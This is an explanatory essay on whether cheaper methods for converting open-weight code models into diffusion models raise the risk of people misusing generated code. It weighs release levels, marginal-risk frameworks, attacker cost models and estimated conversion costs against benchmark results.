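# Cheaper Training of Code-Generating AI Models: Misuse Risk and the Case for Restricting Training Methods

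## The claim that cheaper training makes code misuse easier

Code-generating language models write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Developers build them by training a neural network on very large collections of text and code, and this first, general stage usually accounts for most of the cost. Researchers have found ways to convert a finished model into a different kind of model for a small share of the original cost. The saving helps laboratories with little money. In principle, it also helps people who want programs for fraud or break-ins. Whether it does so in practice, and whether researchers should withhold such methods for that reason, are open questions.

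Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026) present one of these methods in *Don't Retrain—Align* and include a three-sentence statement of its broader impacts. They write that their work can lower the compute barrier (the amount of processing required) to training competitive models of its kind. They add that cheaper conversion can also make code synthesis "easier to scale for harmful or deceptive uses". To address that risk, they propose ordinary model stewardship at deployment, meaning routine care by whoever releases or runs a model. They propose no separate release restrictions because they contribute a training method and no model or dataset.

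NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors for such statements. Under its guidelines, authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application, but they need not note that a generic optimisation algorithm could help someone train a deepfake model faster. Peng and colleagues' method falls somewhere between those cases, since the idea is general but they tested it only on code. They offer no evidence for the danger or the remedy.

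Their statement makes three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that training takes less money or computation, which can be measured in currency or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a processor carries out. The second is that misuse grows as a result. Supporting this causal claim would require finding attackers who lacked a good enough model before, and who get one, or get more out of it, because training became cheaper. The third is a policy claim, that stewardship suffices without limits on methods, and it depends on who converts the model. A company that serves customers can watch for abuse, but a criminal who converts a model on a rented machine is not bound by anyone's terms of use.

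Training costs could fall a long way without changing misuse if the people who would misuse the models already had ones that served them well enough. Researchers call the harm beyond that baseline marginal risk. There is also a tension in Peng and colleagues' reasoning. They trace the risk to cheaper conversion, which their method provides, but they place the duty of care on deployment, which comes later and may be done by someone else.

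### How developers train, convert and score code models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which the model learns from trillions of words and lines of code. Post-training is any later training that adapts the pretrained model, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which rewards the model for writing programs that work. During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which training can continue. An open-weight model is one whose developer has posted the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Cheap conversion depends on open-weight models because it starts from somebody else's checkpoint.

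Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token after another, from left to right. The probability of a whole text is then a product in which each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill in many positions over repeated passes, using the words on both sides of each gap. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes their appeal to their ability to refine a whole passage in parallel, whereas an autoregressive model generates one token at a time and cannot easily revisit an early choice.

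Conversion is further training that turns one kind of pretrained model into another, in this case an autoregressive model into a diffusion model. Peng and colleagues convert a copy of the model by letting it use context from both directions and training it to restore masked tokens, while keeping its internal states close to those of the original. The training is meant to change how the model generates text, since its knowledge of programming comes from the original model.

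To score code models, researchers run what the models write. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, assembled HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and reported results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. Simply drawing k programs per problem gives a noisy figure. They therefore generated a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

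1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random all fail. If 2 programs out of 10 work, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78.

The number of attempts allowed per problem, k, matters when assessing misuse. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Someone benefits from the higher rate only if they can identify the program that works and are willing to pay for a hundred attempts.

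### What developers can release, and what they can take back

"Release" can mean several levels of access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six: fully closed, staged, hosted, through a programming interface (API), downloadable and fully open.

| Layer | Who controls it | Can they withdraw it? | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper describing a method | The authors, until they publish | No, once others have read it | A starting model, data, training compute and the skill to write the code |
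| Training code | The authors and the site that hosts it | Only the official copy | A starting model, data and training compute |
| Training data | Whoever collected it and the site that hosts it | Only the official copy | A starting model, code and training compute |
| Weights | The developer, until the first download | Only the official copy | Hardware to run the model |
| Hosted access | Whoever runs the servers | Yes, for one user or for all | An account, and often a fee |

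Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that whoever hosts a model can identify its users, limit how fast they send requests and block them at any time, but cannot observe people who run downloaded weights on their own machines. Removing weights from a hosting site makes them less available but does not delete copies already downloaded. Solaiman judges that restricting downloads to approved people is also a weak barrier, since recipients can pass the files on. When Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, beginning with a hosted version, the weights leaked after 12 days.

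Solaiman classes technical papers and training code as components for replication, which she rates as high risk because people can repurpose them for harm. Peng and colleagues instead treat a method as needing less caution than a model. The last column of the table explains some of the disagreement. Nobody can recall a method, and people can apply it to every suitable checkpoint that appears later, but it does nothing until someone supplies the checkpoint, data and compute.

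Research groups often publish trained models along with the materials for training them. The release of *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025), a diffusion model for code, included checkpoints, training recipes, data-processing pipelines and the code to run the model. Peng and colleagues' work is also less purely a method than their impact statement suggests. In the NeurIPS checklist, they answer that safeguards do not apply because they release no model with elevated misuse risk, and add that any future checkpoint should come with a safeguards statement. But their paper links to a code repository, *Open-dLLM* (Peng, Zhang and Tong, 2025), that already offers a training pipeline, a dataset and the weights of an earlier converted code model, Open-dCoder. The model's download page, *Open Diffusion Large Language Models for Code Generation*, showed 6,999 downloads in a month, but did not show who wanted the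 model or why.

Open-dCoder is unlikely to worry anyone by itself. It has about half a billion parameters and solves roughly a fifth of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt. But it shows how quickly a rule restricting training methods would also restrict models, because the same researchers tend to publish both. Peng, Zhang and Tong give a good reason for doing so in their project post, where they object that hosted diffusion models such as Google's Gemini Diffusion can be used but not studied, and that even groups that released weights had withheld the training pipelines other researchers need.

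### Harmful and deceptive uses of generated code

Peng and colleagues do not define harmful or deceptive use. Harmful use here means code that does damage when it runs, such as malware that steals or locks a victim's files, or an exploit that takes advantage of a flaw in someone else's software. Deceptive use means code that works because a person mistakes it for something else, such as a fraudulent website that imitates a bank, or disguised software that a programmer installs thinking it is a well-known library. One attack often involves both. The line between misuse and legitimate work is also unclear, since defenders look for the same flaws that attackers exploit.

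A model that can write harmful code may not do so when asked. *Code Red!* (2025), which sorts harmful coding requests into a taxonomy, tested this and found that models were better at avoiding harmful output on copyright than on malicious software. Larger models generally produced less harmful output than smaller ones, and models specialised in code were not consistently safer than general ones. The difference by size matters for cheap conversion because the models people can afford to convert tend to be small.

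The word "scale" in the impact statement is also ambiguous. Misuse can scale because more people can attempt it, or because each person can produce more code.

Most of these concerns about diffusion models already appear in the hazard analysis that Chen and colleagues attached to the 2021 Codex paper. They concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malicious software. It was poor at producing complete malicious programs, although it could write components for them. It was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary automated scanners, and no more useful than ordinary language models for writing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. It rarely suggested a malicious or disguised package unprompted, but it would complete the misspelled name of one if a programmer began to type it. The exception they took most seriously was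 malicious software that varies its own code, because a model that writes each program differently could help such software evade scanners that look for known patterns.

They also watched online forums for signs of criminal interest. They saw enthusiasm for training models, mostly freely available ones, on code, but no mention of using language models to develop malicious software. To counter malicious use, they proposed user review, use restrictions, monitoring and rate limits, all of which depend on the developer hosting the model. A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) developed this analysis into a general framework that ties the hazards to the complexity of the instructions a model can understand and carry out.

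The 2021 analysis is still a good list of hazards, but its reassurance is outdated because it depended on the limits of Codex, and Chen and colleagues expected stronger models to change the assessment. The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters. In *BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026), Ministral 8B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, solved 94% of the HumanEval problems it was given, with one attempt at each.

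### The cost of training and the cost of running

Chen and colleagues reported that turning a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 into Codex took about as much compute as training the original, hundreds of petaflop/s-days, or roughly 10²² FLOP. Five years later, Kuiper and Bagheri converted four open-weight models into diffusion models, each in three to four hours on a single rented processor, for an estimated $11.

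The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI was teaching its model to program, while Kuiper and Bagheri started from models that already could, and their estimate leaves out the cost of training those parent models. Their converted models also lost much of the parents' coding ability. *Context-Tower Conversion Preserves Generation While Freezing Retains Knowledge* (Lu, Zhu and Clark, 2026) reports the same loss with one low-budget recipe, but another design, which keeps an unchanged copy of the parent beside the new model, retained most of the ability. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their own method still needs a strong pretrained model and substantial compute. Conversion has become cheap, but it is harder to convert a model cheaply and have it still code well.

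Training is also only part of the bill. If someone spends T on training and then generates N programs at a running cost of r each, the total is

T + N × r

The training cost, T, is paid once and affects who can have their own model. When the number of runs, N, is large, how much each person can do with the model depends on the cost per run, r. Someone who downloads a finished open-weight model already has a T of zero, without any new training method. Someone who uses a hosted service pays only the provider's price, and the provider can monitor their use. Chen and colleagues already expected that running code models on hard problems could eventually use far more compute than training them.

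Running a model can be expensive even when its weights are free. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight data-centre processors, costing about $200,000 upfront. They also included much smaller models that run on a personal computer, so the cost depends heavily on how capable a model the user needs.

A diffusion model can take less computation to train but more to run. Bertolani and colleagues measured the computation that several models used to answer a set of mathematics problems. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model whose developers started from an autoregressive model, used about 1,200 times as much as Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model of similar size. It used more because a pure diffusion model processes the whole passage again on every pass. Fewer passes would take less computation, but in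 the same experiments the quality of generated code dropped when the models filled in many tokens at once. Peng and colleagues used 128 passes to produce at most 128 tokens, without the cache that lets autoregressive models reuse earlier calculations.

Block diffusion writes a text in successive blocks and applies the repeated passes only within each block, which avoids most of this extra computation. Fast-dLLM, a block model also built from an autoregressive parent, needed less than twice the computation of Qwen3-8B. An attacker who wanted code in bulk would therefore gain little from a cheap conversion to pure diffusion, and would probably do better to run the autoregressive parent unchanged.

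## Theory: how falling training costs spread capabilities

When training gets cheaper, people with little money can train models they could not afford before, and rich companies can train better ones. A simple theory helps show when cheaper training would matter to an attacker. Its assumptions often fail for code models, especially the assumption that people must train the models they use.

### From money to performance

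Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys compute, and compute produces performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute. The function f_h is hardware price performance, the number of operations that money buys, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, the performance those operations produce. Developers can measure performance, p, directly, for example by how well a language model predicts the next token. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance from capabilities, the practical things a model can do, such as solving a coding problem. Performance rises continuously with training, but a capability may appear abruptly once performance passes some level.

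Both functions improve over time, as chips get cheaper for the work they do and researchers find training methods that need fewer operations. Write F(i, t) for the performance that i dollars buy in year t. Then, for any sum of money,

F(i, t + 1) > F(i, t)

As training costs fall, the same budget buys a better model each year. This performance effect leads to the access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance. Suppose reaching that level costs c dollars this year. Next year c dollars will buy better performance, so as long as performance rises steadily with spending, a smaller sum will be enough to reach the original level.

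A conversion method is an improvement in f_a, but only for someone who already has a suitable checkpoint.

### Three budgets and one capability

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three kinds of actor: large investors in compute, secondary actors such as smaller companies, and individuals or research groups with very little compute. They leave out budgets and dates, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls tenfold every year. Someone with a budget of B dollars can afford it after

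t = log₁₀(100,000,000 / B) years

| Budget | Wait if the cost falls tenfold a year | Wait if the cost halves every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | None |
| $5 million | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |
| $50,000 | 3.3 years | 8.2 years |

The slower rate comes from research on image recognition. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) used it in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* to estimate that the cost of training a $100 million model would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. Neither rate is a forecast for code models, but how long their training costs take to fall depends heavily on which rate is closer to the truth.

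Falling costs also help the richest actor. After 3.3 years at the faster rate, $100 million pays for a training run that would have cost $200 billion at the start. The $50,000 group has reached the original capability, but the richest actor still trains with 2,000 times as much compute and has probably found new capabilities.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to others a critical period, in which governments and developers can prepare. In the example, they would have 1.3 years before a well-funded company caught up and 3.3 years before a small group did. They can use this time only if the leader notices what its model can do, and some capabilities are discovered only after release. The leader also may not always be first, because a narrow but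 dangerous capability could first appear in a model that is fairly cheap to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

In the conference version of the same paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) list three simplifying assumptions: each actor's spending stays constant, all actors benefit equally from efficiency gains, and actors can use only the models they train themselves. The conclusion that leaders stay ahead also depends on extra performance being valuable.

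That last condition fails where performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered since. Once leaders reach a ceiling, they stop improving, while falling costs still help everyone below them. Access continues to spread, but the leaders slowly lose their advantage.

Diminishing returns can have a similar effect without a hard ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. They used a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a language model's prediction error, L, to its training compute, C:

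L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the error below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above that level, so the richer developer has less and less to gain. The gap between the richer and poorer developers widens at first and then closes. At the assumed growth rates, it is widest after roughly three years, or after about ten under an older scaling law.

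Prediction error is a poor measure of harm, however, and whether developers on small budgets catch up depends on the measure chosen. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) proves that they eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, provided that their effective compute also keeps growing exponentially. On a measure that has no upper limit and grows reasonably regularly, they catch up only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), which is very slow. Small developers therefore eventually catch up on success rate at a fixed task, which cannot exceed 100%, but they can stay behind on the length of the longest task their models can complete, which has no such limit.

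Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some kinds of misuse, such as helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability or automating a phishing campaign, may do most of their harm once a model can do them reliably. There may be no useful limit, however, to how many targets an attacker can reach, how fast an attack runs or how well it adapts to active defenders. Cheap training might therefore let a small group write a convincing phishing site but still leave it far behind a richer group in how many people it can attack.

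**Growing investment.** Leaders have increased their spending. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader in the example raised its spending 3.6-fold a year, it would be spending nearly $7 billion after 3.3 years, and its compute advantage over the $50,000 group would have grown from 2,000-fold to more than 100,000-fold. The small group would still reach the original capability on the same date, but the critical period for later capabilities would be longer because the leader would discover them sooner. Smaller actors can also raise their budgets. At the faster rate of cost decline, a group with ten times the money would reach a given capability a year earlier.

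**Unequal access to methods.** The assumption that everyone has access to new methods matters most to the case for withholding them. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4. If such secrecy meant that the small group's costs fell only threefold a year, its wait would rise from 3.3 years to almost 7. If the group had to rely on better hardware alone, at the 1.4-fold annual improvement that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume, it would wait about 23 years. That estimate gives the strongest support for withholding methods, but it is too high because methods also spread through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent discovery.

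Even a published method may help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without important innovations of the past decade. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, the researchers estimate that all the innovations together made training about 3,360 times more compute-efficient, compared with perhaps 20 times for a very small training run.

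The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer tested had only about 29 million parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers the same possibility but does not test it, for lack of frontier models trained at sufficiently different scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large training runs, but adds that developers with a fixed amount of compute might find ways to use small runs better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cheap conversion is an example of this, so the historical pattern may not apply to it.

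Results from finished models are less discouraging for small developers, although they also show the value of trade secrets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models. More compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Among major developers, however, the compute needed to reach a fixed and fairly low score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company-specific techniques contributed about equally. This measure includes gains from better data and from training on the outputs of stronger models, which the small-scale experiments left out. Secrecy therefore seems to slow followers most when they train small, cheap models, the kind a poorly funded attacker could afford.

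A company with a better model could find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. According to Pilz and colleagues, this depends on the size of the company's lead, whether the field favours attack, and what regulators allow, since a defensive system may need permission to act inside sensitive networks. The lead is largest over individuals and much smaller over states or companies that train near the frontier. It may disappear near a performance ceiling, although a rich defender can still run many more copies of its model. In some fields, a better model may not help much. For example, a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Leading companies may also lack a commercial reason to build defences, in which case governments would have to pay for them.

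### When attackers can download a model

For code models, the least realistic assumption is that people use only what they train. If a leading developer publishes its model's weights, the group with $50,000 in the example can have the capability that day, provided it has the hardware to run the model. Open-weight models have often matched the best closed ones within a year. On that timetable, the group could download a model with the capability more than two years before it could afford to train one.

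An attacker who wants a model therefore has three options: download one and run it, use a hosted one, or train one, either from scratch or by adapting downloaded weights. Each option has a net value, V, which is what the model is worth to the attacker minus all the costs, including the risk of getting caught. The attacker picks the best:

V = max(V_download, V_hosted, V_train)

A cheaper training method raises V_train to some higher value, V′_train. What the attacker gains is

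max(V_download, V_hosted, V′_train) − max(V_download, V_hosted, V_train)

This is zero unless training becomes the best option. The invented sums below show how little of a saving may reach an attacker.

| Option | Worth to the attacker | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a model | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Use a hosted model | $15,000 | $8,500, mostly the risk of a ban or arrest | $6,500 |
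| Train a model, old method | $12,000 | $50,000 | −$38,000 |
| Train a model, cheaper method | $12,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Train a model, cheapest method | $12,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Cutting the cost of training from $50,000 to $5,000 doesn't help this attacker, because downloading is still better. Cutting it to $1,000 makes training the best option, but the attacker gains only $2,000 even though training has become $49,000 cheaper.

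Converting an open-weight model spreads capabilities only if the converted model is more useful or cheaper to run than the original, because anyone who can convert the model already has it. Most of the weaker conversions described earlier don't meet this condition, since they code worse or cost more to run. A converted model that kept the original's ability and wrote code faster could meet it.

Cheaper training can also help attackers indirectly. A university group might use a new method to build a better model and post the weights, which anyone, including attackers, could then download. The method would have added risk even though no attacker had used it. Restricting either the method or the release of weights could prevent this, but restricting only the weights would leave other researchers free to use the method.

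### Measuring risk against what already exists

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for assessing marginal risk. They ask how much open-weight models add to the risk of intentional misuse, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. An assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
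2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to anything new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their view, none of the six was enough by itself to demonstrate added risk, but this does not mean the studies were wrong.

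In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk to the automated search for software vulnerabilities. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with these models. Attackers had automated tools for this long before language models, and defenders use the same kind of tools to find and fix flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues were also unsure that hosted models were much safer for this purpose, since a provider would struggle to tell attackers from security staff. By contrast, they concluded that open-weight image models had already caused clear additional harm when used to make sexualised images of real people.

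In rating the risk from vulnerabilities as low, Kapoor and colleagues assume that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and not fall behind as models improve. Those assumptions were reasonable in early 2024 but need checking again after each large advance in capability. The low rating also does not cover harmful code in general, because they treat malicious software as a separate threat that needs its own analysis.

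The framework fits the three-option model well, since its baseline corresponds to the attacker's best existing option. It also accounts for attackers' ability to use older tools instead of a language model, which the three-option model omits. Any language model therefore has to be worth more to them than those tools. For a new training method, the baseline must include every model that people can already download, so it is harder to show that a method adds risk than to show that the first release of a capable model did.

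Several methods that each add no risk alone can add some together, so judging them one at a time can miss it. In the invented example, the reduction from $50,000 to $5,000 looks harmless against the baseline of the day, and the attacker's whole gain seems to come from the later reduction to $1,000. But that fivefold reduction alone would have lowered the cost of training only to $10,000, and downloading would still have been the better choice. An assessor can allow for this in the sixth step by stating what further savings are likely. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

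### The argument that cheaper fine-tuning raises hazard

Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning of downloadable models is likely to increase hazard, which they define as the severity and prevalence of sources of harm. They leave two other factors in risk, people's exposure and vulnerability, for later work.

Chan and colleagues use chemical weapons as their example and begin with small groups that already want to carry out an attack. What a group hopes to gain depends on its motives, which cheaper fine-tuning does not change. But an attack becomes easier if a fine-tuned model can help the group past some difficulty. Among many such groups, an attack will become worthwhile for a few that had found it too difficult. Cheaper fine-tuning could also make attacks riskier by helping states catch attackers, but Chan and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because states mainly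 lack sensors in the right places and jurisdiction limits what they can do about attackers abroad.

Chan and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that large developers also benefit from cheaper fine-tuning. They reply that even the largest developers have few staff compared with the open-source community (OpenAI had about 375 at the time) and cannot pursue every project that becomes affordable. The second objection is that pretraining will soon be so cheap that nobody will need to fine-tune somebody else's model. They answer this with their 12-year estimate.

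The three-option model supports them on the direction of the effect. A cheaper method cannot make an attacker's best option worse, so if defences don't change, hazard rises or stays the same. How far it rises is much less certain. An attacker who does best with an unmodified download or a hosted account gains nothing. The gain is also trivial where compute was never the obstacle. For example, making the $11 conversions described earlier free would save an attacker only $11 per conversion.

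Chan and colleagues accept that some attackers lack expertise or data rather than compute. They expect tutorials and free software to make the coding easy, but they are unsure whether attackers could find the data to teach a model something new. They also thought that removing a downloadable model's safeguards was already extremely cheap in 2023, so later methods can save attackers little money on this. Their argument is therefore most convincing where fine-tuning adds an ability the original model lacks, the attacker has suitable data, and the cost of compute is the obstacle.

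Chan and colleagues' view of defence applies less well to software than to chemical weapons. A software company can use a fine-tuned model to look for flaws in its own code, whereas such a model may not help a state trace a poison. The paper mentions this defensive use but leaves open whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cybersecurity.

Chan and colleagues also discuss ways to share the cost of training. If many people could pool their computers, or combine models they had fine-tuned separately, more capable models might come from anonymous developers who could not pay for expert safety testing. Attackers could then download these models even if they could not train their own. Chan and colleagues describe combining models on this scale as highly speculative.

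Chan and colleagues trace the hazard to cheaper training methods, but the technical remedies they discuss apply to models. Developers might make weights resistant to fine-tuning for a harmful task, or remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Chan and colleagues also want to preserve the benefits of cheap fine-tuning, which lets academic researchers study how models fail and communities adapt them to languages that large developers neglect.

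## Training experiments: what it costs to convert or adapt a code model

Whether conversion helps an attacker depends on its price and on how well the converted model codes compared with the original. Peng and colleagues published enough detail about their training runs to estimate the price. They did not publish the original models' scores, but other researchers have tested those models.

### How the conversion works

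A diffusion model has more to learn than an autoregressive one because it must be able to fill in a passage in any order. There are 24 possible orders for four tokens and more than 3.6 million for ten. Peng and colleagues say this is why diffusion models are expensive to train from scratch. They hypothesize that an autoregressive model has already learned the hard part, the structure and meaning of the text, so conversion only has to teach it to write in a new order.

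They start from Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The conversion has five steps:

1. Copy the checkpoint. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen, which means that training never changes its weights. The other copy, the student, becomes the diffusion model.
2. Let the student attend in both directions. Lifting the left-to-right restriction is the only change to the model's design.
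3. Mask tokens at random. For each training text, the program picks a masking rate between almost 0% and almost 100%, then hides each token with that probability.
4. Train the student to restore the hidden tokens. An autoregressive model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the researchers shift the student's outputs by one place to keep that convention.
5. Keep the student's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, close to the teacher's. The teacher reads the same text with nothing masked.

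Training then minimises a loss, a single number that measures how far the student is from both goals:

L = L_diff + λL_align, with λ = 10

L_diff penalizes the student for restoring hidden tokens badly. The penalty is about 0.11 if the student gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if it gives 0.5. L_align averages 1 − cos(h_student, h_teacher) over the layers, where h is a hidden state. Each layer's value is 0 when the two states point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The weight λ sets how strongly training aligns the student's hidden states with the teacher's. Every run, with or without alignment, also includes a third term, taken from the group's earlier work, that gives more weight to tokens the student already predicts with confidence.

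Earlier conversions, including DiffuLLaMA, Dream-Coder and Efficient-DLM, also continued training from an autoregressive checkpoint. According to Peng and colleagues, none tied the new model's hidden states to those of a frozen copy of the old one. Other researchers had already used this idea to speed up the training of image generators.

### What alignment gains

In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues converted the two smaller models with and without alignment. Each run lasted 200,000 steps and used a collection of about 50 billion tokens of largely synthetic coding material from Nvidia. Alignment raised the share of HumanEval problems solved within ten attempts (pass@10) from 24.9% to 31.0% for the 0.6B model and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the 1.7B model. All four figures come from converted models, so the gains measure the benefit of alignment, not of conversion.

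Peng and colleagues also report that alignment makes training up to four times faster. Their training curves show progress by step, and an aligned step takes about a third more computation because the teacher has to process the text too. If the fourfold figure refers to steps, alignment reduces computation by closer to a factor of three.

The gain depends on choosing λ well. Pass@10 was 24.9% without alignment, 22.6% with λ = 1, 26.8% with λ = 5, and 29.3% with λ = 20. Someone who knew the general idea but not the settings could easily get no benefit at first. Publication therefore saves others some trial and error, although repeating that work would not cost much, as the estimates below show.

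Two other experiments reduced the resources needed for the conversion. In the first, the researchers froze the student's word embeddings and the large blocks that process each token separately, and trained only the rest. At best, this roughly doubled training speed, and the 1.7B model's score rose slightly.

In the second, they used a random sample of 0.8 billion tokens instead of the full 50 billion, and the score again went up. This run used less data but no less computation, because it had the same number of steps and went through the small sample up to about a hundred times. Still, a small group can collect or generate 0.8 billion tokens much more easily than 50 billion. But Peng and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs for any of these results, and it is surprising that a random fraction of the data worked better than all of it.

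### What the conversion costs

Peng and colleagues used 16 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, but do not name the model of GPU or say how long the runs took. Their settings are enough for an estimate. Each step processed 96 sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, so the number of tokens was at most

96 × 4,096 × 200,000 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁰, or 79 billion

A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and that merely running a model over a text takes 2. The student needs the first and the teacher the second, so converting the 1.7B model took about

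(6 + 2) × 1.7 × 10⁹ × 7.9 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The rule leaves out some of the computation used to compare tokens in long passages, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. It could also be lower, because not every sequence was full.

We can estimate the cost by assuming that each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of the advertised peak of an Nvidia H100, and rents for $3 an hour, which is close to the price implied by Kuiper and Bagheri's $11 conversions. The 1.7B conversion would then take about 740 GPU-hours, or just under two days on 16 GPUs, and cost about $2,200. At half the speed, it would take about four days and cost about $4,500. If freezing parts of the student does double the speed, the cost would fall to about $1,100.

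Pretraining the original models cost far more. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every model in the family was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The table uses the same assumptions for all three sizes, including a 200,000-step conversion for the 4B model, although Peng and colleagues do not state how many steps that conversion took.

| Model | Conversion compute | Conversion cost | Pretraining compute | Pretraining cost |
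|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $800 | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | $270,000 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | $2,200 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | $770,000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | $5,200 | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP | $1.8 million |

On these assumptions, conversion costs about 0.3% as much as pretraining. The dollar figures cover only the final runs and exclude salaries, failed attempts and data preparation. The ratio is more reliable than the dollar figures because the speed and price of the GPUs cancel out.

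Most of the saving comes from the Qwen Team's decision to release the weights, and a much smaller part comes from alignment. If alignment cuts the computation threefold, someone without the method could reach the same score with the 1.7B model for perhaps $6,600 instead of $2,200, assuming that a longer run without alignment would eventually reach that score. Keeping the method secret would therefore cost that person about $4,400. Trying four values of λ on the smallest model to find a good one would cost about $3,200.

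### What "competitive" means

Peng and colleagues describe the converted 4B model as competitive with public diffusion models. They mainly compare it with Dream-7B, a larger model that was also converted. MBPP and HumanEval are both sets of short Python problems, and the versions marked with a plus sign have stricter tests.

| Benchmark | Converted 4B, one attempt | Dream-7B, one attempt | Converted 4B, ten attempts | Dream-7B, ten attempts |
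|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30.5% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
| HumanEval+ | 27.0% | 50.0% | 56.1% | 53.7% |
| MBPP | 14.4% | 55.4% | 37.0% | 56.2% |
| MBPP+ | 20.2% | 71.5% | 47.4% | 72.5% |

The converted model leads only with ten attempts per problem, and only on the two versions of HumanEval. Its 2.4-point lead on HumanEval amounts to four of the 164 problems. With one attempt, it is behind by about 43 problems.

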